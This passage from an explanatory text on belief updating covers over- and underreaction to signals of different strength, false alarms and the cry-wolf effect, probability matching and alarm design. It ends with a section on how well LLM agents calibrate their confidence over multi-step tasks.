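Suppose that one bag is 60% red chips and the other is 40% red. Drawing three red chips out of three is as strong evidence as drawing ten out of seventeen, because red leads by three in both samples. Either sample multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 1.5³, or about 3.4, and raises its probability from 50% to 77%. But three out of three looks much more impressive. Griffin and Tversky's theory predicts that people will be too confident after small, one-sided samples and not confident enough after large, mixed ones. Edwards's sample of eight red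 chips out of twelve is fairly mixed, so the theory accounts for the low answers.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, replicated part of this result with playing cards. Participants reacted less to several cards than to a single card with the same total evidence. The difference was about the same whether that total was large or small, so it can't by itself explain why people sometimes underreact and sometimes overreact to a single reading.

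### Knowing the direction but not the size

The three economists noticed that in every experiment Benjamin surveyed that used a single signal of this balanced kind, the signal indicated the right answer at least 60% of the time. They expected weaker signals to produce the opposite error.

Their reasoning begins with someone who knows that a piece of news is good but not how good. This person raises their belief by the same moderate amount each time, which is too much for weak news and too little for strong news. Someone with a rough idea of the strength should make the same errors to a lesser degree, because their estimate may be wrong and so they adjust it towards a typical value.

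The model measures a signal's strength, S, as the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign. (This is a measure of total evidence, so it differs from strength in Griffin and Tversky's sense.) A Bayesian adds S to the logarithm of the odds, or subtracts it if the signal points the other way. The person in the model gets the direction right but has only a noisy estimate of S, which is correct on average. If true strengths and estimation errors both follow log-normal distributions, the average perceived strength is

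perceived strength = k × S^β

where β lies between 0 and 1. It equals the variance of log S divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors in log S. The noisier the estimates, the lower β becomes, and the less people distinguish strong signals from weak ones.

To test this, Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people online. In each of twelve rounds, a participant saw one card from either a green or a purple deck, chosen with equal probability, and stated the probability that it came from each deck. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades, in mirrored proportions. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so the proportions were awkward to calculate. The signals had 16 strengths, from a card that was almost worthless to one that indicated the right deck 95% of the time.

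The fitted curve has k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. The table converts it into approximate answers.

| Correct probability | Likelihood ratio | Answer implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 1.02 | 51.1% |
| 55% | 1.2 | 56.5% |
| 64% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 75% | 3 | 72% |
| 90% | 9 | 83% |
| 95% | 19 | 88% |

Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as they were. They overestimated cards that were right less than 64% of the time and underestimated cards that were right more often. Someone who misjudged an alarm from the payment service in the same way would give it a likelihood ratio of about 5 instead of 9. If they used the base rate correctly, they would then put the probability of a failure at 4.8%.

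Reluctance to state extreme probabilities, one of the explanations for conservatism that Benjamin reviews, could account for the bottom half of the table but not the top. Participants also didn't change their answers simply because they felt obliged to, since 96% of them said exactly 50% when the two decks were identical.

A second experiment with another 500 people varied the prior among 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The switch moved only slightly, to 68%, and base-rate neglect was modest. In both experiments the distortion was larger in early rounds and among people who gave more erratic answers, as expected if it comes from noisy estimates. People who said they were less certain also seemed to show more distortion, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

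The first experiment also let participants buy cards before answering. They bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones, given the value of the information. An agent with this habit would waste effort on poor checks and skip good ones.

### Basketball games and market prices

Questions about card decks resemble a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to judge a team's chances in imaginary professional games. They gave the fans the score, the time left and the current probability of a win, then told them whether the next shot went in. A basket late in a close game is much stronger evidence of who will win than one in the first quarter. The researchers used a public calculator based on past games as the benchmark.

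The fans understood that late baskets matter more, but they underestimated the difference. They gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it, switching from overreaction to underreaction in the third quarter. Their sensitivity to signal strength, β, was 0.41, lower than the card players', perhaps because a basketball game is more complicated than a deck of cards.

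In real markets nobody knows the correct probability after each piece of news, so the market study used a test that doesn't require it. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a belief. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. For a Bayesian, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

For example, suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, gets a reading that is right 55% of the time, and then learns the truth. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0. A forecaster who correctly moves to 55% or 45% after the reading has an average total movement of 0.25, which equals the fall in uncertainty. One who overreacts and moves to 60% or 40% averages 0.26, and one who underreacts and moves to 52% or 48% averages about 0.249. Average movement greater than the fall in uncertainty therefore suggests overreaction, and less suggests underreaction.

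Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to over five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in games, when news is weak, and too little towards the end, when it is strong. In basketball, the shift from too much movement to too little came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans had switched. The prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, followed a similar pattern between 1996 and 2018. Months before an option expired, daily news barely reduced uncertainty, but prices still swung. Price movement did not fall below the reduction in uncertainty until about ten trading days before expiry.

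The market evidence is less direct than the experimental evidence, because prices are not the beliefs of any one person and base-rate neglect can also cause excess movement. But traders had money at stake and many chances to learn, so the pattern is hard to dismiss as carelessness by paid volunteers.

### Detecting a change in the environment

An agent often has to decide whether its environment has changed. Cade Massey and George Wu studied this problem in 2005. Participants saw a series of red and blue balls, drawn at first from a mostly red source. At some point the source might switch to a mostly blue one, and after each ball participants gave the probability that it had switched. They knew how likely a switch was and the mix of colours in each source.

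Massey and Wu found that people overreacted most when the balls were a noisy guide to the source and switches were rare, and underreacted most when the balls were a precise guide and switches were common. Their explanation, which they called *system neglect*, is that people respond mainly to the signal in front of them and too little to the system that produced it.

For example, suppose that in a stable, noisy environment there is a 2% chance of a switch before the first ball, and a blue ball has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In an unstable, precise environment, the chance is 20% and the ratio is 9. Now suppose someone ignores the difference and always assumes a 10% chance and a ratio of 3.

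| Environment | Correct probability of a switch after one blue ball | Answer if the person ignores the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and noisy | 3% | 25% |
| Unstable and precise | 69% | 25% |

Participants adjusted to the environment, but not enough. As in Augenblick and colleagues' explanation, their reactions varied less than the evidence did. In Massey and Wu's task, however, people can neglect how often the environment changes as well as the quality of the signal. An operator whose service almost never fails and whose monitor is poor would be especially prone to mistake one odd reading for a failure.

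People are sensitive to how their environment changes. In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, Foucault compared environments that jump suddenly with ones that drift gradually. When an environment jumps, a large surprise probably means that it has just changed, so a person should revise their belief a lot, whereas when it drifts, the fraction of each surprise they should learn from is steadier. Across two experiments, participants adapted their learning in the way a Bayesian model prescribes. This is consistent with Massey and Wu, because a person can recognise what kind of change to expect and still misjudge its rate.

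### Overreacting to weak and strong signals alike

The pattern in the card experiments may not hold everywhere if people can neglect several features of a problem. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, propose that people start with an expectation from experience and adjust it for each feature only as far as they attend to that feature. People who are insensitive to one feature overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Neglecting more features can amplify this pattern, but insensitivity to one feature can also make people too sensitive to another, and they may then overreact to both weak and strong signals. They report experiments that support the model.

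For example, suppose that each alarm from a poor monitor has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, and that alarms are independent. An operator counts the alarms correctly but assumes a more typical ratio of 1.5 for each.

| Alarms | Correct combined ratio | Operator's combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 6.7 | about 3,300 |

The operator overreacts more to twenty alarms than to one, even though twenty alarms are fairly strong evidence, well past the point where people in the card experiments switched from overreacting to underreacting. Because the operator misjudges the alarms' quality, they give too much weight to each additional alarm. An operator who also paid too little attention to the number of alarms, as Griffin and Tversky's theory predicts, would make a smaller error and might even underreact.

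The switch at 64% is therefore a poor general rule for correcting people's judgements. It describes how people misjudged one kind of card, and it differed even between the two card experiments. To predict whether operators will overreact to a particular alarm, a designer has to find out which of its properties they notice.

### Supporting evidence that lowers belief

In the studies described so far, people's beliefs at least moved in the right direction on average. In the *weak evidence effect*, a weak reason for a conclusion makes people believe it less. Psychologist Tania Lombrozo's NHPR article *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* describes a 2011 study in which Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked people how likely the Republicans were to win the US House of Representatives in 2010. Some participants first read that a Colorado newspaper had endorsed a Republican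 candidate in a close race. They rated the likelihood of a Republican win at 56.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.8 among people who had not read this. A separate group agreed that the endorsement supported a Republican win.

The researchers think this happens because mentioning one cause draws attention away from all the others. People who are told about the endorsement focus on how far one newspaper could swing an election, which is not very far, and overlook causes they may otherwise have considered, such as the economy, the polls and the usual losses of a president's party.

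The *faint praise effect*, a related result in which weak praise lowers people's opinion of someone, may be reasonable. If a job reference says only that the candidate has great taste in ties, most employers will think less of the candidate. Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2013 that employers are right to do so, provided that the referee knows about the candidate's competence and would be expected to mention it. Suppose half of all candidates are excellent, and referees praise only the ties of 5% of excellent candidates and 30% of the others. Such a reference has a likelihood ratio of 1/6 and lowers the probability that the candidate is excellent from 50% to 14%. The missing praise is evidence in the same way as silence from a monitor that would normally have raised an alarm.

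The election answers could be reasonable for the same reason if participants assumed that the experimenters had picked the best argument available for a Republican win. But nobody in that study was vouching for the Republicans, and a lone fact in a questionnaire is much weaker evidence of missing arguments than a thin reference is. Experimenters could help test this explanation by choosing the fact at random and telling participants so. If belief in a Republican win still fell, the argument from missing evidence could not explain the drop.

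### Ignoring the least reliable readings

When readings arrive in a fast stream, people may protect themselves from weak signals by ignoring them. Neuroscientists in Paris and Boston showed 60 people sequences of marbles, each covered in a jumble of light and dark patches. The marbles came from either a mostly light bag or a mostly dark one, and after each marble, participants said which bag was in use. The bag changed about once every twelve marbles. In the first experiment, which included half of the participants, the researchers adjusted the images so that people misperceived 20% of them.

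An ideal observer with the participants' eyesight would have named the right bag 87% of the time. Participants named it 77% of the time, which suggests that they made errors both in seeing the marbles and in combining the evidence from them. But a model with enough such errors to match their accuracy changed its answer on 20% of trials. Participants changed theirs on only 15%, about as often as the ideal observer, so something was keeping their beliefs steady.

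The researchers compared five explanations, including a habit of repeating the last answer and lapses of attention. The best fit was that people update only when a marble looks clearly light or dark. According to the fitted model, participants discarded about a third of all marbles. In the second experiment, with the other 30 people, they discarded 33% of marbles that people could classify correctly 70% of the time, but only 14% of those they could classify correctly 90% of the time. Nobody observed the discarding directly, so this conclusion depends on the model.

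An agent that introduces some error with every update can benefit from discarding weak readings, though an ideal agent would lose information by doing so. Suppose each update adds a random error to the log odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A reading with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should shift the log odds by only about 0.1, so the update goes in the wrong direction 42% of the time. A reading with a ratio of 9 should shift them by 2.2, and the error almost never reverses the direction. In simulations of the marble task, skipping the least reliable readings made the agent's decisions more accurate.

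These results seem to conflict with the card experiments, where people made too much of very weak signals, but the tasks differed. The card players had to answer after a single card and had nothing else to go on, while the marble watchers could keep their previous answer and wait for a better look. Augenblick and colleagues limit their theory to signals that people attend to, and mention ignoring very weak information as an exception. An agent may therefore give a weak reading either no weight or too much, depending on whether it considers the reading at all.

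### Bias or incomplete knowledge?

An agent that uses its information perfectly can still look biased to someone who knows more. Suppose half of all sensors are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, and the agent can't tell them apart. With equal prior odds, it should be 75% confident after one report. An experimenter who knows which sensor is which will find the agent 15 points overconfident with the poor sensors and 15 points underconfident with the good ones. But across all the sensors the agent is right 75% of the time, so it is calibrated.

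*Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (Khalvati, Kiani and Rao, 2021) offers this kind of explanation for many errors in judging what one has seen. The data came from two monkeys that watched moving dots and reported whether the overall motion was left or right. A correct answer earned a large drink of juice and a wrong one earned nothing. On half the trials the monkeys could instead take a smaller but certain reward, and they did so more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they declined the safe option, they were more accurate than on equally difficult trials where it wasn't available, so they had some sense of when they were likely to be right.

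Khalvati and colleagues modelled the monkeys as Bayesian agents solving a problem of the same type as the tiger game. The agent doesn't know how strong the motion will be on a given trial, or exactly how noisy its observations are. It relies on a single expectation about strength, learned from all the trials together. The model predicted the monkeys' bets. It also reproduced the *hard-easy effect*, a common finding that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The agent with two kinds of sensor showed the same pattern.

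The model can also explain why noisier images sometimes make people more confident but less accurate. Suppose an agent expects both the motion and the noise in its observations to have a standard deviation of 1. If there is no net motion and the noise is as expected, a typical observation is 0.8 to one side, which justifies 71% confidence in that direction. If the noise doubles without the agent's knowledge, a typical observation is 1.6, and its confidence rises to 87%. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* reviews many experiments in which a change of conditions raises confidence but not accuracy, though they may not all have the same explanation.

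Expectations about the quality of a signal can have a similar effect. *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness* (Olawole-Scott and Yon, 2023) used cues that told participants whether a pattern of moving dots would probably be strong or weak. People were more confident in their judgements when they expected a strong signal, although they were no more accurate. This can be sensible if the cue is usually right. In the sensor example, a label that raises the chance of a good sensor from 50% to 80% should raise confidence from 75% to 84%, even when the label is wrong. Raising confidence becomes a mistake if the agent gives the label more weight than its past accuracy justifies, or keeps trusting it after seeing the signal clearly.

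The same defence applies to part of the card result. If someone's estimates of strength are noisy, pulling them towards a typical value makes them more accurate on average. An experimenter who sorts the answers by true strength will then find overreaction to weak cards and underreaction to strong ones, even if the participant makes the best possible use of those estimates.

But the composition of both decks was on the screen, so participants lacked only the result of a calculation. Their errors also didn't cancel out over the whole set of cards, as they would have if participants had pulled their estimates towards the right typical value. The sixteen strengths averaged about 0.97, while the fitted curve gives an average perceived strength of about 0.78. Participants couldn't have known the range of strengths at the start, which excuses some of the difference. Still, allowing for noisy estimates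 explains the change in the error's direction better than it explains why people underreacted to the cards overall.

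## What do frequent false alarms do to people's beliefs and responses?

The people who judged single playing cards could read the make-up of each deck on a screen, but people who work with an alarm for months learn how good it is mostly from experience. Much of that experience may be false alarms. The *cry-wolf effect* is a tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that has often been false. When the danger is rare, people are right to believe the alarm somewhat less, but an alarm that is probably false may still be worth responding to.

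### One threshold, two kinds of error

*Signal detection theory* treats an alarm as a measurement with a threshold. Suppose the payment service's monitor scores each minute for signs of trouble, such as slow answers, and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Scores are higher on average during failures than when the service is working, but the two sets of scores overlap. If both sets follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is the monitor's *sensitivity*, written d′. A hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% imply a d′ of about 2.6.

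A better sensor raises d′, but moving the threshold doesn't change d′ and only trades misses for false alarms. The table shows this for 100,000 minutes that include 1,000 failures.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 21 | 29,700 | 3.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 100 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 59% | 406 | 990 | 37% |
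| 0.1% | 30% | 701 | 99 | 75% |

The best threshold depends on the base rate and the stakes. If ignoring a failure is about 99 times as harmful as reacting to a false alarm, the best setting is the one in the second row, even though 92% of its alarms are false. If ignoring a failure is only ten times as harmful, the best false-alarm rate is about 1.5%, and the monitor then misses 35% of failures.

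*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) examines alarms for a much rarer danger, car collisions. Radars had become cheap and reliable, but practical constraints still made perfect detection difficult. Suppose a car closes in on another vehicle 50 times a day and, without a warning, one approach in 100,000 would end in a crash. A system with a hit rate of 99.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give the driver a false alarm about every three weeks and a true one about every five and a half years. Only 1% of its alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000.

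Drivers may not treat all these false alarms alike. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish random alarms, which a driver can't connect with anything on the road, from unnecessary ones, which occur when the algorithm identifies a hazard and the driver doesn't. An unnecessary alarm when the car ahead brakes is at least evidence that the radar detects cars, while an alarm on an empty road suggests a fault.

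### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to an alarm system, *compliance* and *reliance*. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds and reliance as the tendency not to act while it is silent.

More false alarms should mainly affect compliance. If the payment monitor's false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 30% and its hit rate stays at 90%, the probability of a failure after an alarm falls from 8.3% to 2.9%. When the monitor is quiet, the probability rises only from 0.11% to 0.14%, so an operator has almost as much reason to relax then as before.

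In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people keep the two responses separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect spoken alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of error to expect.

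| Aid | Failures detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true | Chance that silence is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 56% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 56% |

After a true alarm, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds students with no aid needed to notice a failure. They still reported 93% of the failures the aid detected, apparently after checking the gauge themselves. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

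The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users didn't need to watch for one while it was silent. But in the first seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure, they controlled the ball much worse than students with the perfect aid, and no better than students with the miss-prone aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, while misses seem to damage only reliance. One explanation they suggest is that people notice a false alarm at once but may overlook a miss, so false alarms make them distrust the whole system.

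The evidence on reliance is weaker than the evidence on compliance. Each group had only about eight students, and the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials. Someone who expects an alarm nine times out of ten, and knows that almost half of the alarms will be false, has good reason to check the gauge before the alarm sounds, even if they fully trust that silence means nothing is wrong. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students with this aid took longer to decide once the alarm came. But the delay may only mean that the early look didn't tell them whether something was wrong.

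### Responding as often as alarms are true

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people respond to alarms that are frequently false. They gave 138 students a demanding task and presented alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded about as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called *probability matching*. The other 10% responded to either all of the alarms or none.

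If people choose at random which alarms to answer, matching is worse than the better of always responding and never responding. The table compares the three for 100 alarms, 25 of them true, when answering a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 unit.

| Response | True alarms ignored | False alarms answered | Loss if ignoring a true alarm costs 1 | Loss if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
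| Never | 25 | 0 | 25 | 250 |
| 25 alarms at random | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 206 |

Each extra alarm answered changes the average loss by the same amount, so if answering one reduces it, answering all of them is best. Matching ties with the other rules only when answering an alarm and ignoring it have the same average loss. When a missed danger is serious, the matcher in the table loses nearly three times as much as someone who always responds.

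Du, Huang and Yang (2019) make this mistake in *Not all information is equal*. They describe an airport officer whose alarm has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of alarms are true. They infer that, leaving aside how serious a missed threat would be, the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. But the officer can't tell which 16 contain threats, and checking 16 at random would find only two or three of them.

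A response rate alone doesn't prove that someone is matching at random. A person who could tell true alarms from false ones perfectly would also answer 25 of the 100 alarms, and would lose nothing. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to compare the response rates for true and false alarms.

*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people match their choices to the probabilities of the outcomes even when money is at stake and they can't identify or exploit any pattern. Once the researchers described the strategy of always choosing the more likely option, many of the matchers rated it as better. They may not have thought of it themselves. If so, giving operators an explicit rule about when to respond could help more than urging them to be vigilant.

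### Is a poor aid worse than none?

Real users lose time and attention to a useless aid that an ideal user could simply ignore. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to estimate how accurate an aid has to be before it helps. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies, each between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study tested several levels of accuracy. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's *reliability*, the share of all cases in which it was right. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

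Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, which depends partly on how many people took part. They estimated the crossing point at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without these two studies, the data contain no crossing point.

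The gauge experiment was one of the two, and its results show why a single reliability figure is inadequate. Both imperfect aids were 60% reliable, but the one prone to false alarms worsened performance by more than two standard deviations on each of two measures. The one prone to misses worsened one measure by about one standard deviation and seemed to improve the other slightly.

Reliability is even less informative when the danger is rare. The payment service's check is right in 90% of minutes, but an alarm that never sounds would be right in 99% of them. Rein and colleagues met the same difficulty with Conflict Probe, a program that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead when two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted a large number of harmless encounters that it had correctly not flagged, and below the interval when they counted none.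 The 70% figure is therefore a rough summary of some laboratory tasks, and designers can't use it as a standard for alarms in general.

### The missing cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) studied radar tracks around 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities, and found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with a larger share of false alerts were no more likely to leave a true alert unanswered or respond to it late, and their aircraft did not lose the required separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

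This is good evidence that a high share of false alerts needn't make people miss real danger. But controllers also have a radar picture to consult, and an alert is often a second check on something they have already seen, which makes the study a weak test of the cry-wolf effect. If a controller has already turned an aircraft away, their response to the alert is little evidence of how much they trust it. The effect could still appear when a controller has overlooked the conflict, which is the situation the alert is meant for.

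The share of false alerts in the study was also moderate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at facilities handling en-route traffic were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so a real alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) avoided that problem by having experts review 315 conflict alerts that a West African system generated over 11 months. The experts classified 313 of them as false. A controller there who matched probabilities would respond to fewer than 1% of alerts. Facilities where about half of the alerts are true are a poor guide to how people behave when almost all alerts are false.

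### Alarms that state their own likelihood

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested *likelihood alarms*, which indicate how likely a danger is. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers, and the alarm gave the likelihood that the numbers came from a dangerous condition. The researchers found that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and need not add to their mental load.

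The payment service's monitor could use two thresholds from the earlier table. A score above the higher one would give a "warning", and a score between the two would give a "caution". Over 100,000 minutes, the result would be:

| Signal | True | False | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 594 | 990 | 37% |
| Caution | 306 | 8,910 | 3.3% |
| Single alarm for both | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |

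If switching to the backup prevents ten times as much harm as it causes, the switch is justified when the probability of a real problem is above 9.1%. A warning raises the probability above that level, but the single alarm does not. An ordinary alarm set at the higher threshold would lead to the same switches, but it would discard the cautions, which operators can still use to decide when an easy second check is worthwhile.

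Later results are less encouraging. In four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby aircraft, Colcombe found that alarms with more false alerts worsened tracking and memory. Likelihood alerts, which still interrupt people when they signal only a caution, did not offset the harm from a low threshold. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people received an aid's judgement and its stated certainty on every trial. The aid had a d′ of 3, enough for a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. People used it so poorly that they performed close to the level of the least efficient models the researchers considered. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than individuals combined theirs with the aid's.

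The kind of accuracy figure people receive also affects how well they use a detector. Du and colleagues had 60 people steer simulated drones and search the drones' photographs for threats with the help of an imperfect detector. Some learned how often its alarms and its silences were right, some learned its overall reliability, and some learned how often it was right when a threat was present and when it was absent. The last group depended on the detector less appropriately and scored lower than the other two. The figures that group received are useful only when combined with the base rate, which people tend to neglect. An operator who reads "16% of these alarms are true" doesn't have to do that calculation, but the figure must be updated whenever the base rate changes.

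### Raw data and feedback

An operator with access to the raw data can investigate an alarm before acting on it. Wiczorek and Manzey write that people commonly respond to frequent false alarms by ignoring alarms, which is unsafe, or by cross-checking them all, which reduces productivity. The students whose aid often gave false alarms mostly cross-checked. They caught most of the failures, but more slowly than students without an aid, and their performance on their other task suffered. Raw data are most useful when people can read them quickly, as a controller can read a radar screen.

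Those students also saw after every trial whether they had been right, so immediate feedback did not prevent the damage. Feedback is much worse in ordinary work. If 1% of alarms are true, someone who has answered 100 alarms has a 37% chance of never having seen a true one, and a person in that position may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the alarm is worthless. Pooling the records of many operators would give a better estimate of how often the alarm is true.

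Unannounced drills can also give people experience of alarms that require a response. Suppose one in every 100 alarms is real, and an employer adds 20 drills per 100 alarms that operators can't tell from the rest. The share of alarms they should answer rises from 1% to 17.5%. An operator whose response rate matches that share would answer about one real alarm in six instead of one in a hundred, which is still far too few if the danger is serious.

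## How well calibrated are AI agents about their tools and surroundings?

A language model is a program that continues a text. An AI agent runs such a model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a command. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing another action. Each result is a check, and some are wrong.

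Most methods for measuring a language model's confidence were developed on single questions with single answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) classifies 120 papers on the subject and explains why those methods may not work for agents. Errors carry forward because the model reads its earlier mistakes as part of the record. Even if steps were independent and 99% of them succeeded, an agent would complete ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, and a hundred steps only 37%. The agent may also not learn whether a step was right until the task ends, if at all.

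An agent of this kind has no explicit model of its checks either. The program that watches the payment service stores a hit rate and a false-alarm rate and uses them to update its odds, but a language model has only the text of earlier tool outputs and whatever it learned in training about how far to trust them.

Lin and colleagues' taxonomy lists five sources of uncertainty, each of which calls for a different response. If a language model took over the payment service, it might meet all five:

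- The request is ambiguous. Someone asks it to check "payments", which may or may not include refunds, so it should ask.
- The model lacks a fact, such as which company runs the backup, and should look it up.
- A tool returns something wrong, incomplete or out of date. The agent should repeat the query or consult another source.
- An earlier mistake, such as a misread error code, has carried forward. The agent should go back and plan again.
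- Another agent has passed on an error. Agents that share a model or a data source can all make the same mistake, so their agreement may be weak evidence.

An agent can't work out which response it needs from a single confidence figure. The size of a risk isn't enough to decide whether to stop, either, because emailing the wrong person is harder to undo than opening the wrong file.

### Calibrated steps and a miscalibrated whole

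An agent can be calibrated about every step and still misjudge its chance of finishing the task. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin-flip example. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed only if the same coin flip lands heads. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is calibrated about both. If it multiplies the two probabilities, it gives the task a 25% chance, but the true chance is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the agent still gets 25%, but the true chance is zero.

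For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time will both succeed 81% of the time if they are independent, and 85.5% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. The difference grows over many steps. Lin and colleagues ran agents in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, and used the simulator's built-in planner to judge whether each step took the agent further from its goal. For one agent, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs completed those steps without a bad one.

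### Overconfidence late in a run

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed in the end. Two models answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from more than one Wikipedia page, with at most six steps per question. Two other models did household tasks in ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per task. The gaps in the table are stated confidence minus actual success rate, in percentage points.

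| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were badly overconfident near the end. Gemini, the only leading commercial model among them, got more questions right than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated. However, its figure near the end is based on only 13 forecasts.

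At the first step, Qwen2.5-32B gave itself a 49% chance of success on average, and 66% of its runs succeeded. Of the 15 runs that reached the sixth step, 13% succeeded, but the agent's average forecast there was still about 45%. Most questions took three steps, and the agent got 77% of those right, so a run that was still going at step six was probably on a hard question. The agent could have counted its steps and lowered its forecast, but it seems to have ignored that evidence.

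In ALFWorld, a forecast based only on the step count separated successful runs from failed ones much better than the agents' stated confidence did. The area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.76 for the step count and 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B's confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29. A value below 0.5 means the agent tended to be more confident in failed runs, so an operator would have done better to ignore its confidence. But in Gemini's HotpotQA runs, which were short and similar in length, the step count had an AUC of about 0.5 and the agent's own forecast did better.

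An average over the whole run can hide these errors. Qwen2.5-32B's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency, was 0.125 with all steps pooled, because forecasts that were too low early on offset forecasts that were too high later. A correction fitted to the pooled forecasts reduced the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of correction brought the ECE below 0.001 by making the forecasts nearly constant, which left them calibrated but useless, like the constant agent's.

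The ALFWorld planner also made it possible to find each run's first mistake. On average, it came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B, and both models were about 85% confident in the mistaken action. In about 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the steps used to undo the damage. Harder tasks probably also produced more early mistakes, which would lower the success rate even if mistakes did no lasting harm.

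### Search tools and code tools

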